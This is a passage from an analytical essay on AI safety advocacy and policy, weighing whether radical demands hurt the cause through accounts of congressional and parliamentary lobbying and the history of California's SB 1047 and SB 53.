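Akash, a commenter who also met policymakers, replied that he had asked 20 to 40 of them, all from outside AI safety circles, what annoyed them in meetings or wasted their time. None mentioned radical ideas. The nearest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why their idea was stuck, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it first. Akash concluded that advocates hurt their reputations by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want. He found many policymakers curious about the more speculative dangers, including AI that escapes human control. He thought the best-known attempts to shift the Overton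 window, including Yudkowsky's TIME article, had done a lot of good.

He asked about meetings, though, and a staffer can enjoy discussing human extinction and still advise her senator to avoid the subject. The policymakers who most dislike radical ideas may also have refused to meet him. Even if he had picked policymakers at random, hearing this complaint from none of 20 to 40 people would be compatible with 7 to 14 per cent of all policymakers having it.

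Akash's verdict on the TIME article surprised Levin, who regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as a clearly extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea sound more reasonable. At other times people took it as proof that the "doomers" wanted crazy things and should be ignored, and often as a sign that they were socially clumsy or didn't understand politics. Levin wasn't sure whether the pause letter had done more good than harm, but he was glad of the one-sentence statement on extinction and of public warnings by scientists such as Bengio. He distinguished these from proposals for specific radical steps.

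Levin's remark is some of the most direct evidence for the overreach explanation. A year or so after the article, people he dealt with were using the airstrikes as a reason to ignore AI safety advocates. But he didn't say who they were or whether any of them had ever supported AI safety measures. His account is also compatible with Akash's, since people are often more polite to a visitor in person than when they talk about him to others.

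Levin's main example of a small win was the set of reporting rules in Biden's executive order, which gave a government office the authority to collect information about frontier models. He pointed out that a later government could expand this office instead of having to create one. Trump later revoked the order. But the rules were easy to reverse because they rested on a president's order rather than a statute, not because they were modest.

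### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, began a series of posts about the group because it needed donations. It had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month, so it would soon have to lay off its staff. He therefore had a strong incentive to describe its reception in Congress favourably.

By his count, the group had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years and had never had more than ten full-time staff. He wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Since 406 meetings is only 50 or 60 a quarter and Congress has 535 voting members, he must have meant a core group of congressional staff.

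Many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. When the group raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Staffers were much more receptive to mandatory safety audits. They invited the group back to meet more senior colleagues, and three offices accepted its changes to their own draft bills. Green-Lowe guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would be politically possible only with protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

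The audits were part of the Center's model bill. Even its April 2025 edition, which the group had rewritten to appeal to Republicans, would have let a government office block an AI model whenever the office was not satisfied with the audit. Staff were apparently willing to discuss a maximalist proposal as long as it was not a pause, so they did not clearly prefer moderate proposals.

But they did not adopt it. The bill still had no powerful sponsor, and Green-Lowe thought any binding rule for American developers was at the limit of what Congress would consider. He noted that in Congress's two recent reports on AI, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which cited sources dismissing such risks for lack of rigorous evidence. If moderate binding rules were already at the limit, a more modest bill might not have done much better.

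Green-Lowe blamed party politics for much of the trouble. A commenter suggested that working with the Biden administration had created lasting Republican opposition. Green-Lowe agreed that the association had done harm but doubted that the opposition would last. He said that even in 2025 the Republican staffers he met weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, but that they disliked regulation in general, wanted to be seen rejecting everything Biden had done, and were waiting for Trump's officials to take a position.

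He advised endorsing a bill only if it had sponsors from both parties, which an executive order can't have. He thought Biden's order had improved safety very little relative to the resentment it caused, because a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway.

The Center closed because it ran out of money. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 one funder after another turned it down. According to Green-Lowe, some said politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, and none shared a specific criticism of the group's work. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee partly blames the Center itself for hiring too quickly and giving people jobs that did not suit them. The employee also found that funders hold advocacy groups to a very high standard, partly because they fear clumsy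 advocacy will polarise the issue or entrench bad rules.

The funders' fear resembles the overreach explanation, but it is not evidence that the Center did damage. Nobody the former employee consulted argued that the Center had done more harm than good, though they may have been reluctant to say so to someone who had worked there. The employee also admits that nobody really knows what effect the Center had.

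### ControlAI and the word "extinction"

ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, has kept unusually detailed records of how politicians respond to a blunt warning. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the group's British campaign, which she leads. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. Of those briefed, 42 per cent were from the House of Commons, 35 per cent from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

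She asked them to support a short statement. It cites Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

The staffers and MPs who first saw the text all told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The first ten were the hardest to persuade, because they had no colleagues to follow. García Martínez was surprised to find that politicians' personal backgrounds affected their reactions more than whether they were Labour or Conservative.

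lgonza, in *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, written with a co-author, puts the total at 125 on 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That accounts for roughly 80 signatures at most, so around 45 people must have signed without a meeting or before it began. Some had presumably heard about the campaign from colleagues or constituents, and others may have needed no persuading.

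The group has also been expanding abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. According to lgonza, the group had briefed 18 members of Congress by May. These US figures count meetings rather than signatures.

All these writers want the campaign to grow. García Martínez works for ControlAI, and Andrea invites donors to get in touch. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding. The co-authors disclose this connection and say that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

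They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had recruited parliamentarians about as fast as the best of them. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to sign up 246. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year, but it started with a sympathetic press and broad public support. None of the eight campaigned on AI, so the comparison can't show whether a milder statement about AI would have attracted more or fewer signatures.

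Most of the politicians ControlAI briefs also have little direct power over policy. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but it mainly briefs backbench MPs and peers, and a government could ignore the whole coalition without losing a vote. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI.

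A blunt warning nevertheless led some supporters of the statement to back more drastic measures. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence, though Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* cautions that such bills very rarely become law.

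### Soares's case for bluntness

Nate Soares argued in 2025 that other advocates should be just as frank. He began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reaction helped convince him that the world was ready for the book he later wrote with Yudkowsky. He didn't say how many meetings he had, and he published his argument partly because he was trying to write more before the book came out.

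Soares thinks many advocates who fear superintelligence talk to officials about other risks, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because those sound more respectable. He thinks these advocates mistake their own embarrassment for evidence that officials would react badly. According to him, officials notice when an advocate is holding something back, and an advocate who returns a year later with the real worry has less credibility. He described a dinner in Washington in late 2024 where frankness was so well received that it surprised the other advocates. He says they were blunter in later meetings, with good results.

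Another commenter, Buck Shlegeris, replied that the story showed which worries officials will listen to, not how advocates should express them. He thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that he had found them receptive since 2023, and that blunt advocates had helped bring about the change. One dinner can't settle the disagreement, especially when the account comes from someone whose approach it supports.

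Soares also explains the backlash in almost the opposite way to the overreach explanation. He suspects that SB 1047 did harm by saying too little about extinction, so Cruz and Vance saw it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry and turned against it. This fits many of their public complaints, but Cruz was already mocking doomsday talk in 2023, so a bill that said more about extinction would hardly have won him over.

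An earlier essay, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argues that a diluted warning could backfire later. Suppose officials pass a law because they worry about jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Once companies fix the jailbreaks, the officials will think the problem is solved. Advocates must then ask for stricter rules and admit that they were worried about extinction all along, and the officials may feel misled. The essay's author later partly changed their mind. The argument also assumes that officials would have accepted the full warning.

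### A Democratic cause without voters

Leicht agrees with Green-Lowe that party politics caused much of the damage. He wrote in 2025 that AI safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not enough for safety proposals to become law whenever Democrats won. No notable Democrat had campaigned on AI regulation, and few protested when Vance disowned AI safety in Paris.

Voters also gave politicians little reason to defend AI safety. Most people approve of AI safety rules when pollsters ask, but hardly anyone names AI safety among the issues that matter most to them. Congress sometimes passes technical measures quietly with votes from both parties, but Leicht thinks this works only when the measures cost little. Opponents can present AI safety rules as a threat to growth or to America's lead over China, which gives one party an incentive to turn them into a public fight.

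This partisan explanation is easy to confuse with the overreach explanation, because Republican hostility is consistent with both. They differ on what would have happened if nobody had ever called for a halt and Biden had issued the same executive order. Republicans would still have rejected the order because it was his if the partisan explanation is right, but would have had less reason to if the overreach explanation is right. The remedies also differ, since someone who believes the partisan explanation should look for Republican sponsors and might still ask them for something drastic, while someone who believes the overreach explanation should ask for less, whoever the sponsor is.

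The Senate's vote of 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws fits the partisan explanation better. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits the result to popular opposition channelled by figures such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. More than two years after the pause letter, Republican senators still voted to let states regulate AI when people on their own side asked them to.

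In the same essay, Leicht raised a version of the overreach worry. He feared that a mass movement for AI safety would embarrass the field's experts, because opponents would blame them for whatever protesters did, especially if the same donors funded both. He accepted that radicals can help moderates who are clearly distinct from them, but thought AI safety groups were too closely connected for this to work. A movement built with donors' money might also lead politicians to dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured.

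He reported that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went, and that they readily dismissed advice they could link to major donors. This suspicion seems to depend more on who funds a group than on how much it demands, since a moderate group with such a donor would suffer as much as a radical one. The rest of his argument was mostly a forecast, because attempts to build such a movement had only just begun.

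By 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht treats this as a form of pause. He notes that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced the idea within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". He concludes that the usual benefit of a radical flank doesn't apply, because no moderates were proposing a gentler version of the pause.

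Leicht also worries about the aftermath of a pause campaign, even a partly successful one. Its supporters include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of large companies, and these causes have bigger lobbies than AI safety does. With an election approaching, such a coalition might accept an easy domestic win and put off the international treaty that would make a pause effective. Developers could then move to countries where voters have less influence over them. If the campaign fails, moderates will have learned to treat a pause as the standard example of a bad idea.

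Part of Leicht's argument weakens his case. He expects some lawmakers to condemn the moratorium because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth. If that makes it safer for them to propose audits, the contrast with the moratorium has helped the audits. He also doesn't indicate that Warner and Fetterman turned against other safety measures.

He is promoting his own plan, which starts with transparency and whistleblower protection and then moves to independent assessment of frontier models. A pause campaign competes with that plan for attention. He says he spends much of his time on international AI policy but gives no count of his meetings, so his account of what officials think is harder to check than ControlAI's.

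### Polite officials and willing listeners

Officials have good reasons to be polite to advocates. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humouring such groups is easier than offending them. He pointed to repeated meetings with senior staff as a sign of real interest, and an office that lets a visitor change its draft bill has done more than be polite. Signing a statement is also a stronger commitment than speaking kindly to an advocate, but those who signed the British statement asked only for regulation that the government had already promised, so they took a fairly small risk.

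The officials in these accounts are also not typical. A politician who accepts a meeting about extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who never replies, and lgonza estimates that the signatories make up only about 9 per cent of British parliamentarians. Any officials repelled by radical demands would be the least likely to appear in an advocate's records. This problem affects Levin's evidence less, because he was describing what people said about other advocates.

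Most of the accounts also fail to distinguish blunt warnings from drastic demands. ControlAI's British statement combines a severe warning with a call for unspecified regulation, which a signatory could satisfy by backing a disclosure law. Its Canadian statement goes further, calling on Canada to negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

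| Who asked whom | Warning | Demand | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, congressional staff | Catastrophe | Ban or pause on superintelligence research | Blank stares and a short meeting |
| Center for AI Policy, congressional staff | Catastrophe | Mandatory audits | Interest and further meetings |
| ControlAI, British parliamentarians | Extinction | Binding regulation of an unspecified kind | About half sign after a briefing |
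| ControlAI, Canadian parliamentarians | Extinction | International ban on superintelligence | Members of several parties sign |

The British figures support Soares's claim that politicians can cope with the word "extinction", but they are weak evidence of how the same people would react to a proposed halt. The Center for AI Policy's experience is better evidence of that, because it took two different demands to the same institution and got a much better hearing for the milder one. The Canadian signatures show that some politicians will also accept a drastic demand. But few frontier developers are based in Canada, so a Canadian MP who calls for a ban risks much less than an American senator would.

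## SB 1047, a strict bill that was softened and still vetoed

SB 1047's author softened the California bill partway through, and several critics wrote letters both before and after, which allows a comparison that the lobbyists' accounts do not. If these critics objected mainly to the bill's severity, some of them should have relented once the harshest provisions were gone.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. He amended it several times, most heavily in an Assembly committee on 15 August. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

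### What the amendments changed

The bill covered a narrow class of disasters, which it called critical harms. These were mass casualties, for example from a new biological or chemical weapon, and more than $500 million in damage from cybercrime or to critical infrastructure. Developers of the largest models would have to write a safety and security protocol, test whether a model could help cause such a disaster, and take precautions if it could. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were. The state would also set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

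Wiener had already changed the bill by August. In May it covered models trained with 10^26 operations or with similar capabilities, and he mentioned $100 million only as the likely cost of training one. By August it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also required outside audits, a stricter provision that Wiener had not mentioned in his long description of the bill in May.

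The table compares the text opponents were attacking in early August with the version the legislature passed. Most of the earlier provisions appear as Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, cited them in a letter to Wiener on 2 August.

| Provision | Early August 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, plus covered models that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with 3 × 10^25 operations | Same main thresholds; fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million |
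| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care |
| State agency | New Frontier Model Division, able to change the definition of a covered model from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models inside the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Perjury | Developers certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury | No perjury charge |
| Enforcement before harm | Attorney general can seek fines and court orders, including deletion of a model | Lawsuits only after harm or under an imminent threat, but court orders still possible earlier |
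| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down; the two sides disagreed about copies outside their control | Only models that the developer directly controls |
| Audits | Mandatory outside audit | Still mandatory, with binding state rules for auditors; developers may ignore the auditor's recommendations |

The earlier version was on the border between moderate and maximalist. It relied mostly on testing, audits and safety plans, but it also exposed developers to perjury charges and let a court order a company to delete a model that had not yet hurt anyone. The final version was mostly moderate, though the attorney general kept some power to act before any harm occurred.

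### The charge of strict liability

Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, wrote that he had personally rejected three ideas from major voices in AI because they were too harsh: strict liability for any damage a model caused, a requirement to get a state licence before releasing a frontier model, and a right for any member of the public to sue. The first two were in the model bill that the Center for AI Policy had announced a month earlier.

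Critics such as Weiss-Blatt often described the bill as if it still contained its original, stricter provisions. California's main business lobby, CalChamber, claimed that a developer would be liable for "failing to foresee and block any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm.

If criminals had used a covered model to cause $600 million of damage in an attack on the power grid, the attorney general would have had to prove under SB 1047 both that the model caused the damage and that the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the model's hacking capabilities. A developer that had tested carefully and fixed the problems it found could have won the case. The death of one patient in an attack on a hospital would probably not have counted as a critical harm, and the patient's family could sue for negligence under existing law.

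The charge of strict liability is therefore wrong, but Wiener also understated what the bill would change when he wrote that it merely clarified developers' existing duties. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts often prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses, and that the bill added new duties and fines. The fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the computing power cost $100 million. Wiener called the penalties extremely modest except for repeated, flagrant violations, while Andreessen Horowitz called them massive.

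Andreessen Horowitz's main objection to SB 1047 was that the state would intervene too early, because the bill imposed duties before a developer had begun to train a model. Changing the standard of care could not answer that objection. The firm did not accuse the bill of imposing strict liability, and mentioned the term only in a footnote, to point out that even under strict liability a company has to sell or distribute a defective product before anyone can hold it liable.

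The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" did answer another of its complaints. The bill had defined "reasonable assurance" only as something less than full or practical certainty, so a developer might well have worried that any disaster would look like proof of insufficient assurance. Reasonable care is also open to interpretation, but people in California already have to meet that standard in other activities.

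### The companies before the amendments

Andreessen Horowitz objected to almost every part of the bill. It wrote that the thresholds would soon cover start-ups, that the Frontier Model Division could redefine covered models without real constraint, and that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. It also argued that the perjury clause would make the certificates less informative, because lawyers would advise any executive swearing to a model's risks to list every conceivable danger.

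Some of the firm's claims were weak. It warned that three existing models, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1, already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to computation used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The threshold for models trained from scratch was more than three times higher. The firm also cited start-ups that had raised over $100 million as evidence that they would meet the cost threshold, although companies do not normally spend all their money on training one model.

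Andreessen Horowitz's letter also included objections that no amendment could have met. The firm argued that the bill was unnecessary, because the law already prohibits making biological weapons and hacking into computers, and that it violated the Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce. A firm with these objections will oppose even a mild version of the bill, but it can still use harsh provisions to persuade people who are undecided.

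Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was among those who used the bill's perjury clause to argue that developers could go to jail, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Wiener said the clause covered only deliberate lies to the government. He defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July, and Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind.

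Academics had different interests from investors, but they also worried about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that the bill was "well-meaning" but would restrict open development and leave students without models to study. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, along with students and postdocs from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement opposing the bill and calling its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". CalChamber reported both objections with approval. Li objected to the bill's severity, and the signatories also objected to its focus on catastrophe.

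### Lofgren's first letter and the eight Democrats

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. She accepted that AI needed governing but asked California to put the bill aside for further study.

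Lofgren objected that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage, with no standard test that developers could rely on to determine whether a model might cause critical harm. She also said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored proven problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. She feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off.

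Amendments could at least have reduced the last two objections, which were about the bill's severity. But the first two were about whether California should have a law against AI catastrophes at all before the science was more advanced, and cutting the penalties would not have made the tests more reliable.

On 11 August Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answered Lofgren point by point. He wrote that the bill focused on new pathogens and huge cyberattacks, which Biden's executive order also covered, and not on existential risks of the kind people associate with the Terminator films. He also noted that California passes separate bills on separate problems, and that about 30 other AI bills, many on the harms Lofgren had listed, were still before the legislature. He added that federal officials had recently published draft guidance on managing the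 misuse of powerful models. His strongest argument was that leading companies had already promised, at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, to run the sort of tests Lofgren considered premature.

His answer left open whether the tests were good enough to require by law. Companies can choose their own voluntary tests and change them at any time, but under SB 1047 they would have had to defend their tests to the attorney general. Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

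On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They repeated her points about immature methods and hypothetical risks, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also wrote that the bill would create unnecessary risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit". They sent the letter before the committee adopted the main amendments, so it does not show how they reacted to those changes.

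All eight were Democrats, whose party controlled California and the White House. Republicans' wish to reject whatever Biden had done explains much of the later turn in Washington, but it cannot explain this letter.

### Who moved after 15 August

In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it, and he then adopted many of its suggestions. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between the original and its own proposal, and wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It approved of requiring every frontier developer to have a safety protocol and to be honest about it. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and the unclear relationship between auditors and the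 state.

The bill's strictness mattered to at least one company, Anthropic, and amendments won its cautious support. But Anthropic already wanted some law against catastrophic risks, and its own protocol was similar to what the bill required, so its reaction is a poor guide to how companies that wanted no such law would react to a softer bill.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons, because they are a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, as OpenAI criticised the role of the attorney general and the new board only because they were state bodies.

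No amendment to a state bill could have met this objection. OpenAI probably wasn't objecting to the bill's severity, because its chief executive had asked the Senate in May 2023 for licensing, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported and said they would, respectively, back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing, and pay for AI education. OpenAI could have written this letter because it preferred federal rules to state ones, or because it expected Congress to impose no duties on it.

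Meta and Google had also written to Wiener with concerns. Meta warned that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop and release AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta may have had more reason than most to object, because it gave its models away. Wiener's new $10 million threshold protected start-ups that spent less than that adapting such a model, but it left original developers such as Meta responsible for the adapted versions.

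Eight organisations still opposed the bill and asked Newsom on 27 August to veto it. They included the start-up group Engine, the trade group NetChoice and the free-market think tank R Street Institute. They acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith. Their remaining objection was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024).

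This is a disagreement about the purpose of the law. The groups wanted the state to punish people who use a model to do harm, as it does with other tools. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this approach fails for the most dangerous systems, because the state cannot enforce limits on how people use a system once a company has built it unsafely. His argument supports placing duties on developers, and people who reject it will probably oppose even light ones.

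### Lofgren and Pelosi after the amendments

Lofgren is the most informative opponent in Congress because she wrote again after reading the amended bill. In a 19 August letter to the Assembly speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised "great improvements", including a new public reporting requirement. They supported CalCompute and whistleblower protections, as Lofgren had before, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill "even as amended".

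Lofgren had objected to kill switches on 7 August, but the new letter did not mention them. The two congresswomen argued instead that states should defer to Congress on the subject, a point missing from her first letter, though they conceded that they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean air laws from federal preemption. Their other main objections were the same as before: the science was immature, the bill dealt with speculative misuse, and it would drive developers away from open release.

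Lofgren's central objection, the lack of evidence, was the same in both letters, and the amendments had not addressed it. So the fact that she conceded one point and then raised another doesn't necessarily mean she simply wanted the bill to fail. She had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and by her count the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. She also supported several moderate measures while opposing this bill, so overreach had not turned her against AI safety as a whole.

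Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, issued a statement the same week as the eight Democrats' letter. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). After the legislature passed the amended version, she repeated the criticism in almost the same words on KQED, a San Francisco radio station. Her main complaint seems to have been that the bill's backers did not understand the technology, and softer penalties could not fix that. She denied a suggestion in Politico that she wanted to hurt Wiener because he might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's House seat.

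### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave different reasons from those of the congressional Democrats. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Unlike OpenAI and Lofgren, he rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Washington, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

He objected mainly to the thresholds. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting, and that it applied stringent standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities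 were developing.

Newsom thought the bill covered too few models and demanded too much of those it did cover. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives over-breadth as the reason in its headline, but begins by explaining that he found the bill insufficiently broad.

The amendments slightly worsened the problem Newsom saw in the bill's coverage. Start-ups had asked Wiener to spare smaller developers, and he did so with the $10 million threshold. Newsom then objected that the bill targeted only the biggest models. If his message is taken literally, he wanted a law that covered more developers and varied with how people used a model, as the European Union's AI Act does. Few of the companies that had asked for a veto would have welcomed such a law.

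The thresholds may not have been Newsom's main reason for the veto. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, many of which opposed the bill. A governor who wants to please an industry without seeming careless about disasters might well complain that a safety bill is not thorough enough. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder disclosure law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind by then, but he evidently did not object to such a threshold in every law.

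### Did the first draft set opinion?

On one reading, the amendments came too late. Opponents had organised against the harsher text by May, when Wiener was answering many hostile posts on social media. People who first heard of SB 1047 as the bill that could send developers to prison had little reason to study the version passed in August.

Anthropic's letter is the best evidence for this reading, because by then the company thought the bill was probably worth passing. It wrote that the bill faced so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated the harm of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". It also warned that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules. Anthropic made this argument before the veto, and it is very close to the overreach explanation.

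The supporters' reputation may also have mattered. The Center for AI Safety, which backed SB 1047, had once proposed a much stricter limit on open models. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who also supported the bill, had signed the pause letter. In a letter of 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They meant to reassure readers that it was modest, but an official who suspected a first step towards harsher rules could take this as confirmation. Activists also promoted the bill as a way to "decrease existential risk" in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum within a few days of Wiener telling Lofgren that such risks were not its focus.

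Opponents used this association. When the Assembly passed the amended bill, a director of the trade group Chamber of Progress said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than with the real world. But Lofgren, Newsom, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz didn't mention the pause letter, airstrikes or anyone's plan to license AI developers. Lofgren objected to the bill's concern with catastrophe, and she could have objected to the same thing in a bill that required only a safety plan.

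### Or was any duty unwelcome?

On the other reading, the opponents would have fought any binding rule, and the amendments only removed their easiest arguments. The coalition's letter supports this, because the coalition acknowledged the changes and then objected to regulating development at all. So does Andreessen Horowitz's claim that existing law was enough. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener added that several of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's other AI bills, such as those on deepfakes and watermarks. If he was right, those companies also opposed rules unrelated to catastrophe or the AI safety movement. But he named no companies, and he had an obvious interest in making his opponents look impossible to satisfy.

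The order of events also makes the first reading less convincing. The state Senate passed the harsher version 32 to 1 in May (Ding, *Nancy Pelosi slams California AI bill*). Prominent Democrats in Congress came out against the bill only in August, when it was close to passing. Lofgren said she was writing because it had moved faster than she expected. Opponents of any bill work harder as it gets closer to becoming law, so the opposition could have grown in August even if the first draft had shocked nobody.

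California's legislators were the largest group of officials who had to take a position on the bill, and they passed the final version "overwhelmingly" (Michigan Public, 2024). They had as much chance as anyone to hear about the pause letter and the dispute over perjury, so drastic proposals and a harsh first draft did not put most of them off. However, the Assembly Appropriations Committee split along party lines in August, and legislators can vote for a popular bill while expecting the governor to veto it.

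The bill seemed to be popular. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the congressional Democrats that 77 per cent of likely California voters supported it, with strong support in both parties. He did not name the pollster, and he worked for Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors. People who know little about a bill also tend to respond to the pollster's description of it, so a poll that emphasised safety tests could get a very different result from one that emphasised fines for start-ups. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that fear of angry voters drove the veto.

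The opponents who rejected regulation of development on principle fit the equal-hostility explanation well. Anthropic fits the overreach explanation better, because it cared how strict the bill was and changed its position when Wiener made it less strict. Lofgren fits neither very well. She welcomed the moderate parts of the bill and objected to the rest mainly for lack of evidence, so she might have supported a bill limited to public reporting and whistleblower protection. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had opposed the bill to take the lead on the provisions they had praised, such as whistleblower protection.

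## Disclosure laws and whether milder bills met less hostility

After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53, a milder bill on frontier models. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Both bills had the same author, passed the same legislature and went to the same governor, so they offer the closest available comparison between a strict proposal and a mild one. New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws, while the White House and some investors tried to stop states from regulating AI developers at all.

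### What Wiener dropped and kept

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that break it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Wiener kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and its plan for CalCompute, but dropped its outside audits, its shutdown requirement and its duty to take reasonable care against critical harms.

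Suppose again that criminals use a covered model to cause $600 million of damage to the power grid. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued the developer for failing to take reasonable precautions. Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty only if the developer broke one of the law's rules, for example by ignoring the framework it published or hiding the incident. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost the developer $10 million if the model took $100 million of computing power to train.

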